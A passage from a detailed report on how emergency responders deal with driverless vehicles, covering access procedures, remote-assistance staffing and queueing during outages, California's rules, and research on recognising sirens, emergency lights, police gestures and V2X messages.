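Responders first need to find out whether anybody is in the car. Waymo tells them to look through the windows or ask its staff. A passenger is not a driver responsible for the car, and Zoox says its riders are not the right people for responders to deal with. A passenger may still be able to help, though. For example, unbuckling a seat belt or opening a door in a Tesla causes the car to park.

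When police stop a Tesla, its doors unlock automatically if the car is empty, but not if it has a passenger. A responder can ask the company to open the doors, or reach through a lowered front window and pull the mechanical release. A responder who needs to drive the car away should normally let the passenger out first, unless the passenger is injured or the street is more dangerous than the car.

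A taxi driver would probably shake a sleeping passenger awake, but in a driverless car, company protocols often require remote staff to ring 911 if the passenger doesn't respond. Dispatchers in Austin treat the call as a possible heart attack if the staff can't tell whether the person is breathing. Roger Patterson, an ambulance commander, told councillors that only about 3 per cent of such calls end with a trip to hospital, according to Transport Topics' *Robotaxi passengers are falling asleep, prompting 911 calls*. Crews still have to get into the car each time.

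An electric car with a flat drive battery can't travel, though its smaller 12-volt system may keep the doors and screens working for a while. If the 12-volt system fails too, most of the procedures above won't work. A Waymo can't shift out of park. A Tesla's touchscreen goes blank, Tow Mode becomes unavailable, and responders may have to break a window to reach a door handle. They can open the bonnet by connecting a portable power pack to two wires behind a cover in the front bumper, although Tesla advises against restoring power after a crash because of the risk of fire. A Zoox's doors and audio link have about five minutes of power after a crash that disconnects the main battery.

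The loss of a network connection is more worrying, because it can affect every car in a district at once. Waymo's staff presumably can't authorise manual mode in a car they can't reach, and Tesla's badge check needs a working camera link. Responders can still open a door to stop a Waymo from driving off, but to clear the road they would have to push or tow it. A Kodiak lorry depends less on its own connection, because the immobilising switch works locally and the company can read out the lockbox code over any telephone. Torc's button and Motional's key would work even if no telephone did, as should any override meant for disasters.

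### Training

Companies rely on training to make up for the differences between vehicles. Waymo says it has trained more than 35,000 responders in person, at over 150 agencies. It publishes separate guides for the Jaguar and the Ojai, and a protocol for California. Its outreach team usually demonstrates the car to local agencies before public service begins, according to FireRescue1's *When there's no driver to talk to*. Austin also trains its responders to troubleshoot driverless cars.

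Waymo and the Governors Highway Safety Association (GHSA) have added a free online course that is also open to tow-truck operators. Its three modules cover how the cars behave, how to approach them, and how to free passengers and disconnect the battery. Participants can take a quiz at the end and download a certificate. The course can teach an officer to leave a door open, but it gives little practice at doing so at night, amid smoke and ambulance sirens.

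Training 35,000 people is a serious effort, but the United States has roughly a million firefighters, most of them volunteers, as well as its police and ambulance crews. Many work far from any driverless taxi service, though driverless lorries may reach them sooner. Training can also go out of date. Digital Trends described an earlier 41-page Waymo guide with two procedures for the same Chrysler minivan, because only some had an emergency stop button. In Texas, Trefz and colleagues combined the companies' procedures into one guide for responders and another for recognising the vehicles. Several companies started or stopped operating in the state during the 20-month project.

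### One control for every make

Responders would have much less to remember if a single switch or key worked on all driverless vehicles. On 27 February 2026, the Texas Department of Public Safety's *Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) page listed 18 interaction plans from 16 companies.

Zoox's rescue sheet and much of Tesla's plan already use the headings of ISO 17840, an international standard for telling rescuers about a vehicle's hazards, so firefighters know where in each document to find information about the battery or the towing points. The standard doesn't make the vehicles' controls alike.

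Lifts show that a common control is possible. American lifts have a firefighters' mode, in which one key switch calls the car to a set floor and another, inside the car, lets a firefighter operate it. Since 2007 the national safety code has specified a standard key for new installations, so a crew can use an unfamiliar lift from any manufacturer. But the key is easy to buy, and a master key to thousands of moving taxis would tempt more people to misuse it.

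The companies have a good argument for controlling access themselves. A company employee can check that the caller is a real officer, see whether anyone is in the car, and warn that a wheel is damaged. Waymo (2024) lists "secure protocols" for manual disengagement among the features it developed with emergency officials in San Francisco and Phoenix, and reports that the inspection company TÜV SÜD found its responder programme consistent with industry standards. There are also sound mechanical reasons why a lorry with air brakes can't respond to a switch in quite the same way as a small electric taxi, and a rule that fixed every detail now might be a poor fit for the next generation of vehicles.

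City officials are more concerned about who does the work. Carroll objected to responders having to act as roadside assistance for Waymo. Paige Ellis, an Austin council member, made a similar complaint to The Austin Chronicle about the cars that blocked ambulances on Guadalupe Street, saying that having to contact the company was a poor use of police and ambulance crews' time. Both complaints support faster help from companies more directly than a universal switch. But a crew that has to deal with a car will lose less time if the control is familiar and doesn't require a call.

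A standard control is most justified for stopping a vehicle and keeping it stopped. A marked switch in the same place on the outside of every vehicle could disable automated driving once the vehicle was stationary. Like an industrial emergency stop, it would stay latched until a responder released it. It should work without a network connection or a code. Pranksters could use the switch to strand a taxi, but they can already do that by standing in front of one or leaving a door open.

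A control that moves a vehicle justifies more security, because a thief could use it too. The company could keep its identity check as the normal route and add a local key that works only if nobody answers within, say, 30 seconds. Every use would leave a record of which key was used and when. Engineers would still have to decide what the key does in each vehicle. In a Jaguar it could release the steering wheel and pedals, and in a Zoox or a Cybercab it could switch on a control that moves the vehicle slowly while held.

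## Reaching a remote human who can command the vehicle

Until vehicles have a local control like that, a responder who needs one moved usually has to go through the company. According to SFMTA, San Francisco's firefighters start with hand signals. If the car doesn't respond, they talk to the company through the car's outside speaker and microphone. If the company's employee can't reposition the car remotely, the company may release the controls so that a firefighter can drive it away. The crew loses time on each failed attempt.

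### From the call to a clear road

Suppose a fire captain finds an empty driverless taxi blocking the entrance to a street where a house is burning. She can speak to the company through the car, call its emergency line or ask her dispatcher to call. If she speaks through the car, the company immediately knows which vehicle she means, but the car must be online and a fire engine's pump may drown her out. The dispatcher works in a quieter room but can't see the street, so he has to relay the company's questions and the captain's answers by radio.

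On a quiet day, a caller may wait only seconds for an answer, but one San Francisco dispatcher's call during the December 2025 power cut lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. The person who answers may also need to find a colleague, because companies such as Waymo certify staff only for particular kinds of request.

The employee must then identify the car and the caller. A captain who phones has to read a number off the car or give its location, and if three white Jaguars are lined up on the same block, the employee may select the wrong one. Asking for the caller's badge number also takes time, as Deputy Constable Banda found in Dallas.

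The employee sees the scene through the car's cameras. These may show the hose beside the front wheel but not the fire engine waiting round the corner, so the captain has to explain where the car must go. Zoox's staff can see and hear what the car detects and check its planned actions. Motional's staff see only what is outside the car, so they can't tell whether a passenger is asleep on the back seat.

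The command is usually a suggested path, which the car's software may follow, adjust, delay or reject. If the employee has misunderstood the captain, the path may lead further into the burning street. Waymo gives the example of a car that waited because a cyclist was about to enter the suggested path. Waiting was sensible on an ordinary street, but firefighters walking back and forth beside a car could hold it there for a long time.

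Finally, the captain has to confirm that the road is clear, because the car may move forward ten metres and stop again, still in the engine's way. Waymo's remote assistants return to a general pool after giving advice, so a second request may reach somebody who knows nothing about the first. Whoever sends the command should stay on the line until the captain says the engine can pass.

Responders can reach a company quickly and still wait a long time for the road to be cleared. During the power cut, city staff got through to Waymo about the ambulance near Natoma Street but were still waiting for a recovery crew 27 minutes later. On Grant Avenue, the dispatcher was stuck on hold. California's new requirement that companies answer responders within 30 seconds would have helped on Grant Avenue, but probably much less near Natoma Street. Companies should therefore record how long each call takes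 to be answered and how long the road takes to be cleared.

### What remote staff can and cannot do

In February 2026 Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies about their remote staff. All seven replied in writing, including Aurora (2026), which develops driverless lorries. Markey's office set out the findings in *Remote Back Seat Operators*, which also includes figures the companies supplied later. The table gives the one-way network delay in milliseconds, unless otherwise stated.

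| Company | What remote staff can do | Where they work | Network delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | Answer the car's questions, suggest a path | Arizona, Michigan, two cities in the Philippines | 150 from the US, 250 from abroad |
| Tesla | Change the path, nudge the car forwards or backwards, unlock doors, reboot systems, drive it as a last resort | Austin, Palo Alto | Not given |
| Zoox | Assess the scene, suggest a path | Several US centres | 333 at worst |
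| May Mobility | Approve the vehicle's proposals, suggest others | Ann Arbor, Michigan | 100–140, 500 at worst |
| Motional | Approve or suggest a path, direct the vehicle to a safe stop | Las Vegas | 300 from the vehicle, 80 to it |
| Nuro | Give limited, structured input | United States | 200 |
| Aurora | Give information and advice | Coppell (Texas), Pittsburgh | Not given |

Tesla is the only one of the seven companies whose staff may drive a vehicle remotely on public roads. They can take over only when the car is moving at 2 mph or less and everything else has failed, and they can't exceed 10 mph. Tesla told Markey that this lets it move a badly placed car promptly, without waiting for a responder or its own field team. That is what the fire captain needs, but the car checks its connection quality and its own systems before it accepts a command, so remote driving may be unavailable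 in a disaster that has damaged either.

Waymo has a much narrower tool. If a car has stopped in the lane beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained employee can prompt it to move onto the shoulder at 2 mph, with the steering at fixed angles. By February 2026, Waymo had never used this tool outside training. It would not have helped in Dallas, where the car was sideways across a city street.

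Waymo said it had never used remote driving because remote driving is far more sensitive to network delay than remote assistance. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels four metres at 30 mph, 1.3 metres at 10 mph and 27 centimetres at 2 mph. Waymo's argument is therefore sound for normal driving but much weaker for clearing a lane at very low speed. A slow remote-driving mode seems a reasonable compromise. Tesla has one but has not disclosed how often its staff use it.

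At the other companies, the software makes the final decision. All seven assured Markey that it would ignore dangerous advice. But the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates serious transport accidents, found that a Waymo had illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign extended after relying on incorrect information from a remote assistant. This case shows that the software can accept a bad instruction, though not how often it does. At a fire scene, that might mean driving past a firefighter who is trying to keep traffic out.

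The software can also make the opposite mistake and reject a path that a firefighter beside the car can see is safe. This mistake can delay an ambulance, and none of the seven replies includes a rate for it. A company that sets its software to accept advice more readily will probably have fewer blocked roads but more incidents like the one with the school bus. Making that change only at very low speeds would limit the harm.

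### How many there are and how companies train them

Waymo had about 70 remote assistants on duty worldwide at any given time, for some 3,000 taxis, according to Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026). That is about one for every 43 cars. The assistants answer requests rather than watch the cars continuously, and Waymo says each exchange typically lasts only seconds. The other six companies didn't publish staff numbers.

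Police officers and fire captains depend on a smaller group, Waymo's Event Response Team, which handles collisions, deals with the police and arranges towing. The team works only in the United States. About half of Waymo's assistants are American, so the team probably has no more than 35 people on duty at once, and perhaps far fewer. They serve every city where Waymo operates, so an emergency in one city could leave few free for the others.

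By October 2026 the fleet had grown to 4,000 cars. Waymo told Markey in February that requests per mile had fallen over time, so its staff would not need to grow as fast as its mileage. But the state figures Hubbard reported show no such fall in California between the second and third quarters of 2026. If the rate stays flat, Waymo will need roughly five times as many assistants for the 20,000 cars it plans to have by the end of 2027, just to handle ordinary requests.

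Markey's staff particularly criticised Waymo's use of workers in the Philippines, who hold Philippine rather than American driving licences. No other company in the investigation used staff abroad. Waymo replied that these workers learn the local road rules, must have clean driving records and good English, and don't handle the most complex emergencies. The extra tenth of a second of network delay hardly matters when the employee needs several seconds to study the scene. Familiarity with American roads matters more, because someone who has never driven behind an American school bus may not realise what its stop sign requires. Markey's staff asked whether the assistant in the school bus case had an American licence but did not have the answer.

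Training for remote assistants varies by company. Motional's takes about 60 days and includes classroom lessons, a closed course and supervised work. Waymo has its assistants practise on recordings of real events, certifies them separately for each type of request and retests them every six months. If an assistant makes a mistake, Waymo immediately withdraws their certification until they retrain. May Mobility and Tesla also use simulations. None of the seven companies describes training its remote staff alongside fire or police crews, though that would be a good way to find out whether responders and assistants understand each other.

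Fatigue affects this work too. May Mobility gives its staff ten minutes' rest for every 75 minutes worked, while Aurora's staff work 12-hour day or night shifts with breaks. An assistant near the end of a long night shift may be slower to recognize a hose lying across the road.

The investigation found that every company refused to disclose how often its remote staff step in. Markey (2026), in a letter of 31 March to the federal road-safety agency, accepted that remote staff are not inherently unsafe and may be an important backup, but asked the agency to investigate how companies use them. Responders have good reason to want figures on how often remote staff step in, because a company's routine workload determines how many people it has free when an emergency begins.

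### California's rules for remote staff

There are no federal standards for remote drivers or remote assistants. California adopted detailed rules for both in April 2026, in section 227.38 (remote drivers) and section 227.40 (remote assistants) of the California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*.

A remote driver must have held a licence for the previous three years, with no more than one violation point and no at-fault crash that injured or killed anyone. Drink- or drug-driving convictions in the previous ten years also disqualify an applicant. Remote drivers of heavy lorries must follow the same working-hour limits as drivers in the cab.

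The rule requires a remote assistant to have only a valid driving licence and certification for each type of request. It doesn't specify which country must issue the licence, though the company's records must show where each one was issued. So Waymo's Philippine staff could apparently qualify, despite Markey's objections.

The rules also set out what an assistant must be able to do for a responder:

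- The assistant must be able to bring the vehicle to a controlled stop in its current path and keep it there.
- During a traffic stop or inspection, the assistant must comply with police commands and must not make the vehicle move until an officer directs it to.
- The assistant must be able to immobilise the vehicle, follow responders' instructions, let a responder move it if it has an override, "or" cause it to move as a responder directs.

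The "or" in the last rule could matter because it leaves unclear whether the assistant needs all four abilities or only one. If all four are required, a company whose software can reject every suggested path may not comply, because its assistant can't be sure of making the car move. If one is enough, a company could comply by giving its assistant only the ability to immobilise the car, which wouldn't help an ambulance stuck behind it. The state presumably meant something between these readings, but it should clarify the text before a company has to defend its own interpretation.

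California asks each company to describe how it assigns requests and decides how many staff it needs, but sets no minimum. A company's safety case (its argued evidence that the vehicles are safe enough) must also give the average and maximum network delays, but California sets no limit on them. This flexibility is sensible for ordinary days, since vehicles that rarely need help require fewer staff. It is harder to determine how many staff a company needs when all its vehicles need help at once.

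### The arithmetic of a queue

Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, estimates staffing with the Erlang C formula, which call centres use for the same purpose. The formula gives the chance that a caller has to wait, based on the number of staff on duty (N) and the load (A). The load is the number of requests per hour multiplied by the average request length in hours, which equals the average number of staff busy at once.

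P = X ÷ (S + X)

Here X = (Aᴺ ÷ N!) × N ÷ (N − A), and S = 1 + A + A² ÷ 2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹ ÷ (N − 1)!. N! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to N, so 3! is 3 × 2 × 1.

Goodall assumes that a vehicle needs help once in 397 hours of driving and that each request takes five minutes. A fleet of 1,000 vehicles on the road would then make about 2.5 requests an hour, for a load of 0.21. With one employee, 21 per cent of callers would wait. With two, X is about 0.025 and S is 1.21, so P is about 0.02, which means that about 2 per cent of callers would wait, for just under three minutes on average.

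The 397-hour figure is the average time between disengagements of Waymo's automated driving system in California in 2018, and a disengagement is not quite the same as a request for help. Hubbard's figure for the third quarter of 2026 is newer, at roughly one remotely assisted stop every 200 miles. At an assumed average speed of 15 mph, that is one request every 13 hours, about thirty times as often as in Goodall's example.

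At that rate, 1,000 vehicles would produce a load of 6.25, and the company would need 13 staff to keep fewer than 2 per cent of callers waiting. If a typical request takes 30 seconds instead of five minutes, the load drops to about 0.6 and four staff are enough. Actual demand is probably somewhat higher, because Waymo's cars also send many requests that they resolve themselves before anyone answers. Still, 70 assistants for 3,000 cars seem more than enough on an ordinary day.

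An emergency can cause many cars to request help at the same time. Suppose each of the 1,000 vehicles sends one request within ten minutes, and each takes five minutes to handle. The load is now 500. The formula no longer works for a team of 70, because requests arrive faster than the staff can handle them and the queue grows throughout the surge. After ten minutes, the team has handled 140 requests and 860 cars are still waiting. Even if there are no further requests, the last car in the queue will wait about another hour.

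Whether 70 people could handle the same surge depends on how long each request takes. At 30 seconds each, the load would be 50 and they could keep up, but they would start to fall behind once the average request took more than 42 seconds. A blackout is likely to make requests longer as well as more frequent, since a dark and crowded junction takes longer to assess than a badly parked van.

Hiring enough people to meet demand in the worst ten minutes isn't realistic. A load of 500 would require more than one employee for every two cars, which would remove much of the saving from not having drivers. Goodall calculates that about 19,000 remote operators, working in shifts, could support all driving in the United States if every car drove itself. But about 147,000 vehicles are on the road in Boston at any moment, and if they all needed help at once, they would overwhelm that national workforce.

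### The backlog during the power cut

As a precaution dating from its early days, Waymo had its cars check with remote assistants at some junctions where the traffic lights were out. This had worked during smaller power cuts. On 20 December 2025, traffic lights began failing at about noon, and the cars had no notable difficulty at first. Around 5 p.m., requests to the assistants rose far above normal, and some cars waited at junctions for delayed replies.

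A car waiting for an answer delays the traffic behind it, including other cars from the same fleet. Stanford CIS, a centre for internet law, noted that some robotaxis were blocking others that evening, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. Assistants who handle each car as a separate request may not realise this, and could spend a minute finding a path for a car that can't move until the one in front has gone.

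At a hearing in March 2026, Waymo's representatives blamed the same surge for delays on the emergency line for responders as well as in remote assistance, according to SFCTA. City dispatchers made 31 calls to that line between about 3 and 8 p.m., totaling two hours and 36 minutes. SFMTA says they spent a large majority of that time on hold. An emergency line needs dedicated staff whom the company doesn't reassign when ordinary requests pile up.

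San Francisco received the most reports of trouble between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended rides. Suspending rides doesn't move cars that are already stuck, and cars returning to depots may have to cross more dark junctions. Waymo therefore told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back in waves. It had started recalling some cars at about 3 p.m. because its own facilities had lost power.

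The emergency line had failed before. On 8 June 2025, while San Francisco was running its emergency operations centre, dispatchers called Waymo five times, for a total of 38 minutes, and got no effective response. The company dealt with the problem only after the mayor sent a text message. There was no citywide power cut that day, which suggests the line was already unreliable.

Since then, Waymo has added an internal alert that goes off when requests about dead traffic lights suddenly increase, and staff can now mark a whole region as blacked out so that cars there need fewer confirmations. It has also given its emergency line staff more training and introduced a system for dealing with the most urgent problems first. At the hearing, Waymo declined to say when it would have the capacity to respond faster.

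Reducing the number of requests is probably the best of these changes. If 829 cars can cross dark junctions without sending a request, the company no longer needs hundreds of extra people for a power cut. But the next surge may have another cause, such as floodwater or smoke, which a setting for blackouts won't help with. Sorting requests by urgency will help in any emergency, provided responders' calls go to the front of the queue.

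Zoox takes a more general approach. It monitors how busy its remote staff are and, if they are overloaded, can call in more people, transfer work to another centre or put fewer taxis on the road. This should work whatever causes the overload, but only if the company acts early. A taxi has to drive somewhere to get off the road, and by the time the queue is long, the streets may already be full.

### When the network fails

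Even a company with enough staff can't help a car it can't reach. The mobile network may fail in a power cut or become overloaded by a crowd, as apparently happened to Cruise in San Francisco in 2023. The company's centre can also fail. If one of Waymo's centres does, Waymo automatically passes the work to another, so a fire alarm at a centre in Arizona shouldn't strand taxis in Austin.

Several of the seven companies told Markey that their vehicles get to safety on their own if they lose contact. Waymo's cars can keep driving until they find a suitable place to pull over. Motional's stop in a safe position, moving to one if necessary. Aurora's lorries might pull off the motorway if nobody answers a request. Markey's staff regard this as an admission that the vehicles depend on remote help, but stopping is also a sensible precaution, because a company can't warn a car about a closed road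 if it can't reach it.

The California DMV requires companies that test driverless vehicles to monitor their connection to the vehicle continuously and to use a redundant network. The companies must describe what the vehicle does if the connection weakens or fails, and who is responsible for it once it reaches a minimal risk condition. The rule doesn't specify where the vehicle should stop. A second mobile network may fail along with the first if a blackout cuts power to both companies' masts.

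Where a disconnected car stops matters a great deal to responders. A car that stops as soon as it loses contact could block a junction, and a whole fleet doing so could block a district. Cars should keep going, if it's safe, until they are clear of junctions, fire stations, hydrants and hospital entrances. They can store a map of these places and use it without a network. But they shouldn't drive for miles looking for a perfect space, because they might enter an emergency scene that nobody can warn them about.

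Once it has parked, a car that nobody at the company can reach should make it easier for people nearby to take control, because its identity check then only keeps responders out. After a minute or so without contact, the car could start accepting the local key proposed above for cases in which nobody answers. It could also show on an outside display that it is offline, so that the captain doesn't waste time talking to it.

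Reconnecting can also be dangerous if the car then carries out an old command. A remote assistant may have told the car to reverse just before the link dropped, and by the time the link returns, a paramedic could be kneeling behind the rear bumper. May Mobility says its system prevents vehicles from carrying out expired commands, which is a good rule for every fleet. The car's sensors should detect the paramedic, but the paramedic's safety shouldn't depend on that. When the connection returns, the car should stay where it is until an employee has looked at the scene again and, if responders are present, asked them whether it may move.

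## Signals between responders and vehicles

If a driverless car could follow an officer's gestures as a human driver does, the officer would not need a key or a phone call to direct it. The car would have to detect the gesture and interpret it correctly, and the officer would need some sign that it had. Researchers have worked on both gesture recognition and ways for the car to respond, but mostly in separate studies, and rarely with responders.

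| Signal | Direction | What it must establish |
|---|---|---|
| Siren | To the vehicle | A responder is near, in which direction, and whether the siren is approaching |
| Flashing lights | To the vehicle | Which vehicle belongs to the responders, and whether it is moving or parked |
| Cones, flares, tape | To the vehicle | Where the closed area begins and which way round it is open |
| Hand signal | To the vehicle | Who is giving the order, what it is, and which vehicle it is for |
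| Digital message | To the vehicle | Who sent it, from where, and whether it is still current |
| Mode lamp | From the vehicle | Whether software is in charge of the driving |
| Display or speech | From the vehicle | What the vehicle is about to do |
| Acknowledgement | From the vehicle | Which order the vehicle has accepted, and whether it can carry it out |

### Sirens and flashing lights

A siren can reach a car before its cameras have a view of the fire engine. The software has to pick the siren out of traffic noise and then locate it, for example by comparing when the sound arrives at several microphones. According to *Enhancing Road Safety with AI-Powered System for Effective Detection and Localization*, few such research systems had left the laboratory by early 2025, because background noise, changing acoustics and limited hardware made them less reliable on real streets. Waymo's taxis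 react to sirens, but there seem to be no public figures on how reliably the taxis locate them.

The car's body also blocks sound from reaching microphones on its far side. Seegert, Taupitz and colleagues (2026), in *Spatio-Temporal Calibration of a Vehicle-Mounted Microphone Array for Autonomous Driving*, dealt with this by bursting balloons around a full-size vehicle fitted with eight microphones. Lidar located each balloon and a camera timed the burst, so the team could work out how much to trust each microphone. After about a dozen bursts, the microphones could track a moving sound source to within a few degrees of the lidar's measurement.

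*AcousticBEV* (2026) describes a larger array of 32 microphones along the roof frame. Its dataset has 4,980 samples from 164 scenes, recorded at a standstill and at speeds up to 50 km/h. Both projects locate sound sources in general, so they don't show how well a car would separate two sirens or cope with echoes between tall buildings. Direction matters because a car should clear the lane for a siren behind it, but a siren that stays in one place ahead may mean the street is closed.

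Flashing lights help when a crew has turned its siren off, as many do at night. In *A 360° Multi-camera System for Blue Emergency Light Detection*, Vacalebri-Lloret, Banchero and colleagues (2026) collected 3,049 images of European emergency vehicles from online videos and trained software to find lit blue lamps. On the 455 test images, the software found 94.1 per cent of the emergency vehicles, and 94.9 per cent of its detections were correct.

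The team then parked a car with one small blue lamp at various distances from a car with four cameras. The table shows the share of video frames in which the software detected the lamp.

| Distance | Day | Night |
|---|---|---|
| 20 m | 100% | 100% |
| 30 m | 98% | 100% |
| 40 m | 63% | 99% |
| 50 m | 23% | 93% |
| 60 m | 6% | 59% |
| 70 m | 0% | 31% |

A car travelling at 30 mph covers 40 metres in three seconds, which is enough time to brake but not to choose another street. A full-size light bar should be detectable from further away, and a car needs only a few good camera frames to detect a lamp. Still, California's rule on making way is written for a red lamp that drivers can see from 1,000 feet, or about 300 metres. Software trained only on blue lamps might miss a red one.

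At night, emergency lights are easier to detect, but the vehicle carrying them can be harder to detect. For *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) filmed a white Honda through the front camera of a Tesla Model 3, for 15 seconds with emergency lights off and 15 seconds with them on, and ran four widely used object detectors on the video. With the lights off, the detectors' confidence that the Honda was a car stayed above 90 per cent. With the lights on, the confidence of at least three of them fluctuated, at times falling below 40 per cent. Software typically ignores detections below a set confidence, so it could miss a parked police car for several frames.

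The effect appeared mainly in the dark. Feldman's team used publicly available detectors to test cameras from seven driver-assistance systems, because it had no access to Tesla's software. A driverless taxi with lidar has another way to detect a parked car, but a car that relies on cameras alone should at least treat a flashing lamp as strong evidence of a vehicle beneath it.

### Cones, flares and tape

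A driverless car can detect a cone fairly easily, but it must also interpret cones as a group. Three cones in a row across a lane close it, whereas three stacked on the pavement have no effect on traffic. Tandon and colleagues attribute some abrupt stops at roadworks and temporary closures to software that fails to recognise how such objects change the traffic rules.

Tape is harder to detect because it is thin, it moves in the wind, and most of a lidar's beams pass above or below it. Flares are small, bright and smoky. There seem to be no public test results for either, though robotaxis have dragged barrier tape down a street. Fire crews also improvise, and may close a road with only a hose and a parked engine. A sensible design would treat any unfamiliar barrier across a lane as a closure and have the car turn off before reaching it, because a car that stops at the barrier may block the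 next ambulance.

### How software reads a hand signal

To follow a police officer's gesture, a car has to get through five steps.

1. Find the people. A detector picks out each person in the camera images, including an officer who takes up only a small part of the picture.
2. Estimate their pose over time. The software marks points on each body, such as the shoulders, elbows and wrists, and follows them from frame to frame. A single frame isn't enough, because a raised arm can belong to several different gestures.
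3. Classify the gesture. The software compares the movement with the commands it knows and gives each one a probability, with "no gesture" as one of the options.
4. Decide whether it counts as an order to this car. The person must have authority over traffic, and the gesture must be for this car and not the one beside it.
5. Replan. The car works out a path that follows the order and is free of collisions. *FDMB-YOLOv11*, which presents a method for recognising police gestures in different lighting, points out that this means overriding the maps, signals and traffic rules that normally determine what the car does.

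Published accuracy figures mostly cover the third step. *RSC-GestureNet* (Li, Gao and Fu, 2026) tests a system that recognises the eight standard gestures of Chinese traffic police. The system tracks 17 points on the body and bases each answer on a window of the previous 32 frames, or about two seconds of video. If its confidence is too low, it gives no answer. It correctly named the gesture, or the absence of one, in 93.3 per cent of 16,758 test windows. It reported new gestures an average of 0.15 seconds after they began, not counting the time needed to process the video, plan a path and brake.

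A program that always answered "no gesture" would have scored 56.6 per cent on the same test, because the officer gave no signal in more than half of the windows. "Stop" was the hardest command for the system, which missed 9 per cent of the stop windows and was wrong in almost a fifth of its "stop" answers. When it missed a stop signal, it usually reported no gesture, which Li and colleagues regard as better than reporting an order to move. But a car that detects no gesture goes back to obeying the traffic light, and will drive on if the light is green.

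*GestureFuse* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes a second, later system by some of the same researchers and reports 88.8 per cent accuracy on 1,965 windows from only five recordings. The system scored 0.89 out of 1 when the officer faced the camera and about 0.76 when seen from the side. The lower side-view score would matter on the road, because an officer who faces one street at a junction stands side-on to another. The system also read 22 per cent of windows showing a stop signal as no gesture. This version uses frames from after the moment it is classifying, so it couldn't run live in a car.

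Tandon and colleagues cite a more accurate system, which recognised gestures almost 97 per cent of the time and took about 0.6 seconds. However, its designers tested it under easier conditions, in a controlled setting with a fixed set of gestures.

### What the gesture tests leave out

Videos used to train software to recognise traffic gestures often show people who are not directing real traffic. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes?* (2025), a survey of datasets, describes one public collection of police gestures as 21 videos of people imitating eight Chinese signals, some of them indoors or on a pavement. The labels in that collection also start later than the gestures, which rewards software for recognising a gesture late.

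*Interactive Cognition of Self-driving* describes a newer dataset of 250,760 images of police gestures. Three cameras on the front of a vehicle recorded them at several distances and in varied light and weather, so they are much closer to what a car encounters. However, three cameras running at 30 frames per second would produce that many images in about 46 minutes, so the number of different officers and junctions matters more than the number of images.

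None of these tests covers a firefighter in bulky gear who signals through smoke with a torch in one hand. American officers also improvise, so a system trained on eight formal Chinese gestures would recognise only some of their signals. General-purpose models trained on huge collections of images and text might cope better with informal signals. *Can Vision-Language Models Understand and Interpret Dynamic Gestures from Pedestrians?* (Bossen, Møgelmose and Greer, 2025) tested three such models on eight short clips of one actor in front of a white wall. Even people found some of the gestures ambiguous, but licensed drivers who described the same clips scored 0.70 out of 1, while the models scored between 0.14 and 0.39.

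That test was tiny, and the models were small enough to run on a single graphics card. They also received only eight frames at a time, about a quarter of a second of video, although some gestures last several seconds. *OmniTraffic* (2026) tested 11 larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro, on questions about traffic scenes in general. The best model got 72.4 per cent right, while ten people without special training averaged 92.9 per cent. The models were good at recognising special vehicles but much worse at working out what signals meant. Companies have since released stronger models, so the gap has probably narrowed.

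The fourth step, deciding whether a gesture is an order to this car, has had the least testing. Many gesture recognisers reduce a person to a moving skeleton so that clothing and background don't cause errors. This makes them better at recognising arm movements, but it also removes the uniform, which is the main cue human drivers rely on. A separate part of the software would have to detect the uniform, the patrol car and the person's position in the road.

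Software can read a bystander's wave about as well as an officer's, so reading a gesture correctly does not establish whether the person making it has authority over the vehicle. In *Gesture Matters*, Mahdi, Rezaei and Merat (2026) classified ordinary pedestrians' gestures in real traffic videos as "stop", "go", a thank-you or greeting, or nothing, with 87 per cent accuracy.

Working out whom a gesture is for is just as difficult. Two of Bossen and colleagues' clips show an actor stopping the camera's car while waving other traffic on. Their scoring counted only the gesture meant for the camera's car, so it didn't test whether a model could tell the two apart. *Looking and Listening Inside and Outside* (2026) suggests adding sound, because a whistle or siren signals that something unusual is happening and can help link an officer's gesture to the car it is for.

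Small errors add up over the five steps. If the software got each step right 95 per cent of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get the whole sequence right only 77 per cent of the time. An officer can repeat the gesture to give the car another chance, but will know to do so only if they can tell the first attempt failed.

### Digital messages

A fire engine could also announce its presence by radio, using V2X, or "vehicle-to-everything", communication. *Network Optimization Aspects of Autonomous Vehicles* (Krecht, Budai and colleagues, 2023) describes two main versions. Dedicated short-range communication, or DSRC, sends messages directly between nearby devices in a radio band around 5.9 GHz. Cellular V2X builds on mobile phone technology, and can either use the phone network to cover a wider area or send messages directly without a phone mast. In 2024 the American radio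 regulator decided to phase out DSRC in favour of cellular V2X.

A fire engine on a call would broadcast several times a second that its siren is on, along with its position, direction and speed. A car two streets away could clear the lane before the siren was audible. A traffic light could broadcast its colour and the time until it changes, so a car wouldn't have to detect a red light against a low sun.

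To exchange signals, a fire engine needs a radio, accurate positioning and a connection to its siren switch, and a traffic light needs a radio connected to its controller. The car needs a receiver and software that checks whether a message is genuine and concerns the road ahead. All three must use the same message format. Krecht and colleagues note that V2X formats are strict and poorly suited to bulky data such as raw lidar scans, though a short warning from an ambulance would fit easily.

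In a related test, Krecht's team had a drone detect an obstacle that a car's own sensors could not and send the car a warning. The team knew in advance which machines would take part and set up the network by hand. On a real street, vehicles that had never connected before would have to do so within moments, and then disconnect.

Radio messages can't replace cameras. Officers on foot, cones and hoses usually have no transmitter that can send messages to a car. Many emergency vehicles and traffic lights would lack the equipment for years. A power cut could disable a traffic light's radio along with its lamps, just when officers step in to direct traffic. And a message that an ambulance is 200 metres away doesn't specify which way the car should move.

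Machine-readable road data has a similar gap. Tandon and colleagues describe the Work Zone Data Exchange, a US Department of Transportation initiative that publishes lane closures and detours in real time. It covers only areas where local agencies take part. It also suits planned roadworks better than a fire that has just started, because nobody has had time to enter the closure.

Unlike gestures, messages can carry a digital signature that proves who sent them. An officer's portable radio might broadcast a signed message that an authorised person is directing traffic at this junction, and the car's cameras would then read the officer's gestures. That would solve the uniform problem, but the car would still have to work out what each gesture means and which car it is for.

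### Lamps, displays and speech

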